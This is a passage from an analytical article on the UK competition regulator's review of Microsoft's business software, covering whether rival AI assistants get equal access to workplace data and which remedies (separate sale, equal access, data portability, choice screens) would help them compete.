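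The CMA published a roadmap with its proposal, listing the areas where it would gather more evidence. Ingham reports that, on AI, it wants to know whether customers can freely choose the best tools and whether other providers have a "level playing field" against Copilot. It will also examine whether people are put off buying an alternative when Microsoft's package already includes the same features, which was the Commission's concern about Teams. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, adds that the CMA wants to make it easier for developers to connect their products to Microsoft's. According to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026), the roadmap also covers communication tools, security software and the cost of running Microsoft's programs on rival clouds.

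These are plans for an investigation. The CMA has provisionally found that Microsoft is powerful and that customers find it hard to leave, but it has not found that Microsoft made any company's assistant worse.

Most respondents want the CMA to go further. *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (Adshead, 2026) reports that in June, 25 organisations supported designating Microsoft. Google supported designation again in the autumn and cited the Teams remedy as a precedent for prompt intervention, although that remedy took five years. Google sells the main competing suite and would gain from rules on Microsoft, so the number of supporters is weak evidence of the merits of designation.

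### Do rival assistants get worse access?

The most specific allegation concerns Work IQ, Copilot's source of work context. Outside assistants can read a company's mail and files through Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's general API for such data, but the anonymous provider says Copilot gets better access to Teams meetings, protected documents, whatever the user has open in an Office program, the map of who works with whom, and permissions. The provider says that outsiders can get some of this through Work IQ, but that many of those routes require the customer to have a Copilot licence.

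The provider cites a post on Microsoft's blog, *A closer look at Work IQ*, for the licence condition. It is more cautious about the consequence for customers, saying they "may need" to buy a Copilot licence to give another company's agent the fuller context. It also says Microsoft's marketing presents this access as a reason to prefer Copilot to Claude Enterprise, the version of Claude for large organisations.

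Microsoft told the CMA that customers can add AI products from Google, Anthropic and others through "the same extensibility points and APIs that Microsoft itself uses". It did not mention Work IQ. It listed GitHub, Copilot Studio, Azure AI Foundry and Windows 11 as places where it supports MCP, the open standard for connecting assistants to tools. The first three are mainly for people who build software, the fourth is an operating system, and companies don't keep their email in any of them.

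Both accounts could be accurate. Anthropic might use the same Work IQ interface as Copilot, and its customers might still have to buy a Copilot licence from Microsoft to use it. A company that wanted only Claude would then have to pay for both assistants.

Microsoft's best defence is security, and it has published a test on this point. In May 2026 it asked Copilot and several rival tools to summarise the same file in SharePoint, its file-storage service, under different restrictions. In some cases the rival tools read files that rules against data leaks should have blocked. ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise can also work from a synchronised copy of the files, with permissions as they stood at the last update, so someone removed from a project could still get answers from its documents until the next update.

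Microsoft chose the files, the rules and the rivals, so the test is unlikely to favour those rivals. But the AI provider also lists protected documents among the things that outsiders can't handle as well as Copilot. The two sides seem to agree that rivals do worse with these documents, but disagree about why. The gap is the rivals' own fault if Microsoft offers them the controls that Copilot uses and they haven't built them in, but if Microsoft keeps those controls for Copilot, it created the security problem that it cites.

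The CMA could run a fairly clean test because Microsoft also uses Anthropic's models. According to Kahn, Copilot Cowork is built on Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The CMA could take companies that have both products and give each product the same office tasks, running the same model. Any difference would then come from access to the company's data and from the software around the model. Repeating the test with the files pasted in by hand would remove most of the difference in access, and any remaining gap would be due to the software.

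The provider makes two further complaints. Microsoft gives Copilot the best positions inside Teams meetings and the Office programs, where rivals can only offer add-ons. Since April 2026, Microsoft has also trained its models on what individual users type into GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, unless they opt out. The provider believes competitors can't get equivalent data. The first complaint resembles the dispute over default browsers and search engines, where there is good evidence that placement matters. The data complaint is weaker, because every maker of a coding assistant collects data from its own users.

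### The case against intervening

*Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), praises the CMA for deciding against a separate strategic market status investigation but objects to this one. ITIF filed the comments through a project named after Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who thought that the competition that matters comes from new products replacing old ones, and that the hope of temporary market power motivates firms to develop them.

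Schumpeter's argument has some force in office software. If assistants eventually make Word unnecessary, a regulator who spends years dividing up today's suite will have studied the wrong market. Forcing Microsoft to share each new feature would also reduce its reward for building one. But a company can replace Word gradually only if the new product can read the company's existing files and work with the programs it keeps. Someone who accepts Schumpeter's argument therefore still has a reason to care about access to those files and programs.

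Microsoft also argues that its rivals' user numbers are inconsistent with it having entrenched power, since Gemini has over 900 million monthly users and ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. Those are worldwide totals that mostly reflect personal use. They show that Microsoft doesn't dominate assistants, but the CMA's concern is that Microsoft controls what an assistant needs in an office.

Microsoft also says that every large software company now adds AI to its products because customers expect it. This is a good argument against banning integration, but a much weaker one for charging extra to connect another company's assistant.

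Microsoft cites a report by Okta, which sells sign-in software, as evidence that customers mix suppliers. By Microsoft's account, 48% of Okta's customers use both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. But Okta competes with Microsoft's sign-in product, so its customers have already shown that they are willing to buy from a Microsoft rival. The figure also includes companies that use Workspace only in one small subsidiary. The Commission thought this kind of partial multi-homing had done little for Slack.

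### Slack's data and WhatsApp

Rivals have also complained about Salesforce's control of workplace data. Salesforce, which has owned Slack since 2021, changed the terms of Slack's API in May 2025 so that other software companies could no longer copy and store customers' messages in bulk. This affected companies such as Glean, whose product searches all of a customer's workplace software and works faster from a stored index. Salesforce said it was protecting customers' data, but it also sells its own AI agents. Slack, whose complaint started the Teams case, therefore now has the same motive as Microsoft, although far fewer offices use Slack than Microsoft's software.

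The WhatsApp dispute concerns access to users. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's rules for businesses to exclude general-purpose assistants from 15 January 2026, which left Meta AI as the only one in the app. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule while it investigated, and the Commission opened its own case. The Italian order came about two months after the announcement, which shows that an authority can act quickly by issuing a temporary order before its final ruling.

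Losing WhatsApp did not make ChatGPT worse, since people could install its app. Glean, however, became worse for every customer that used Slack when it lost the stored messages. Authorities that want to protect the quality of rivals should probably worry more about cases like Slack's, where customers can't avoid the restriction by opening another app.

### Which remedy addresses which problem?

The earlier example of a suite with a built-in assistant can show what each remedy does. The suite owner's assistant is worth £40 a month to the customer, the rival's is worth £50, and each costs £8 to run. The owner includes its assistant free and withholds work context from the rival's, which lowers the value of the rival's by £5. Switching costs the customer £6 a month. The rival survives only if it can charge at least £8.

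| What the authority requires | Rival's highest price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Below zero: it would have to pay the customer £1 |
| Data portability that halves the switching cost | £2 |
| Equal access to work context | £4 |
| A suite without the assistant for £8 less | £7 |
| Equal access and portability | £7 |
| Cheaper suite and portability | £10 |
| Cheaper suite and equal access | £12 |
| All three | £15 |

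In this example, no single remedy is enough for the rival to win customers, even though its assistant is better. With a switching cost of £4, the cheaper suite alone would be enough. But the example suggests why an authority that removes only one obstacle may see little change and wrongly conclude that customers preferred the owner's product.

**Separate sale** works through the price gap, and it has worked badly without one. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player, but Microsoft could charge the same price for both versions. By Microsoft's count in 2006, it had sold fewer than 2,000 copies of the version without the player, compared with more than 35 million of the ordinary one. In the example, the gap equals what the owner's assistant costs to run. This is a reasonable minimum, because a smaller gap would shut out even an equally efficient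 rival with an equally good product. An authority would also have to watch negotiated discounts, since Microsoft could cancel out a gap in list prices by offering large customers a better deal on the full package.

Customers must also know that the cheaper version exists. In July 2026 the CMA (2026) opened a consumer-law investigation into whether Microsoft misled households when it added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans. The CMA is asking whether customers got clear information before renewal about their options and the difference in cost.

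**Equal access** is the remedy that most directly protects the quality of rivals' products. In the weaker version, rivals can request access. Apple has promised the CMA that developers can request access to features of the iPhone's software and that it will consider their requests fairly and objectively, as Kennedys describes. The authority then has to judge each refusal separately. The AI provider proposes a stronger version, borrowed from the Commission's rules for Apple, in which Microsoft could build Copilot only with APIs that are open to everybody. Microsoft could then no longer degrade a rival's access without also degrading Copilot. The main advantage of the stronger version is that the regulator doesn't need to understand every interface.

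The proposal has drawbacks. Microsoft would have to document and secure each connection before using it in its own products, which would delay new features, and it would have less reason to invent connections that rivals could use right away. The proposal would also fail if it left out price. A high price for Work IQ wouldn't hurt Copilot, because Microsoft would be paying itself, but it would be a real expense for Anthropic's customers. The Commission learned this after its other 2004 order, which required Microsoft to give makers of rival server software the information they needed to work with Windows. Microsoft charged so much for that information that the Commission fined it €899 million in 2008, which a court later cut to €860 million.

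**Data portability** makes it easier to leave a supplier but doesn't help a customer who wants to keep the suite and add a better assistant. The EU's Data Act, whose switching rules began to apply on the day of the Teams decision, mainly addresses leaving. Customers of cloud services, including online office software, can leave with at most two months' notice and take their data with them. The supplier normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, the Act as adopted in 2023 bars suppliers from charging for switching. They may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, so the rules are less useful to a company in the first year of a three-year agreement.

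The Act would have a modest effect on the 1,000-person company that considered replacing its whole suite. Moving mail and files accounted for £120,000 of its £1,254,000 bill, so more than 90% of the cost would remain even if the Act made that part free. For an AI assistant, the most valuable things to export would be its stored memory and the rules it follows for a customer. It is less clear what a rival could do with them, as users who have moved their memory from ChatGPT to Claude have found.

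**Choice screens** address inattention, and Europe has tried them before. In 2009 Microsoft promised to show Windows users a menu of browsers. The Commission counted 84 million downloads through the menu by November 2010, although a download doesn't show which browser people went on to use. Microsoft then left the menu out of an update to Windows 7 for 14 months, so about 15 million people never saw it, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million. The AI provider cites the fine as a reason to prefer binding rules to voluntary promises. But the browser promise was already binding, so the case instead supports checking compliance, which a trustee does under the Teams settlement.

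*CMA probes Microsoft business software over browser choice* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that browser makers now want the CMA to look at Windows again. A menu of assistants would suit a household that has just bought a laptop. In a company, the IT department decides which assistants staff may use, so a menu shown to each employee could offer products that the company blocks. It would make more sense to offer the administrator the choice when the contract is up for renewal, and to show the price of the suite without Copilot alongside it.
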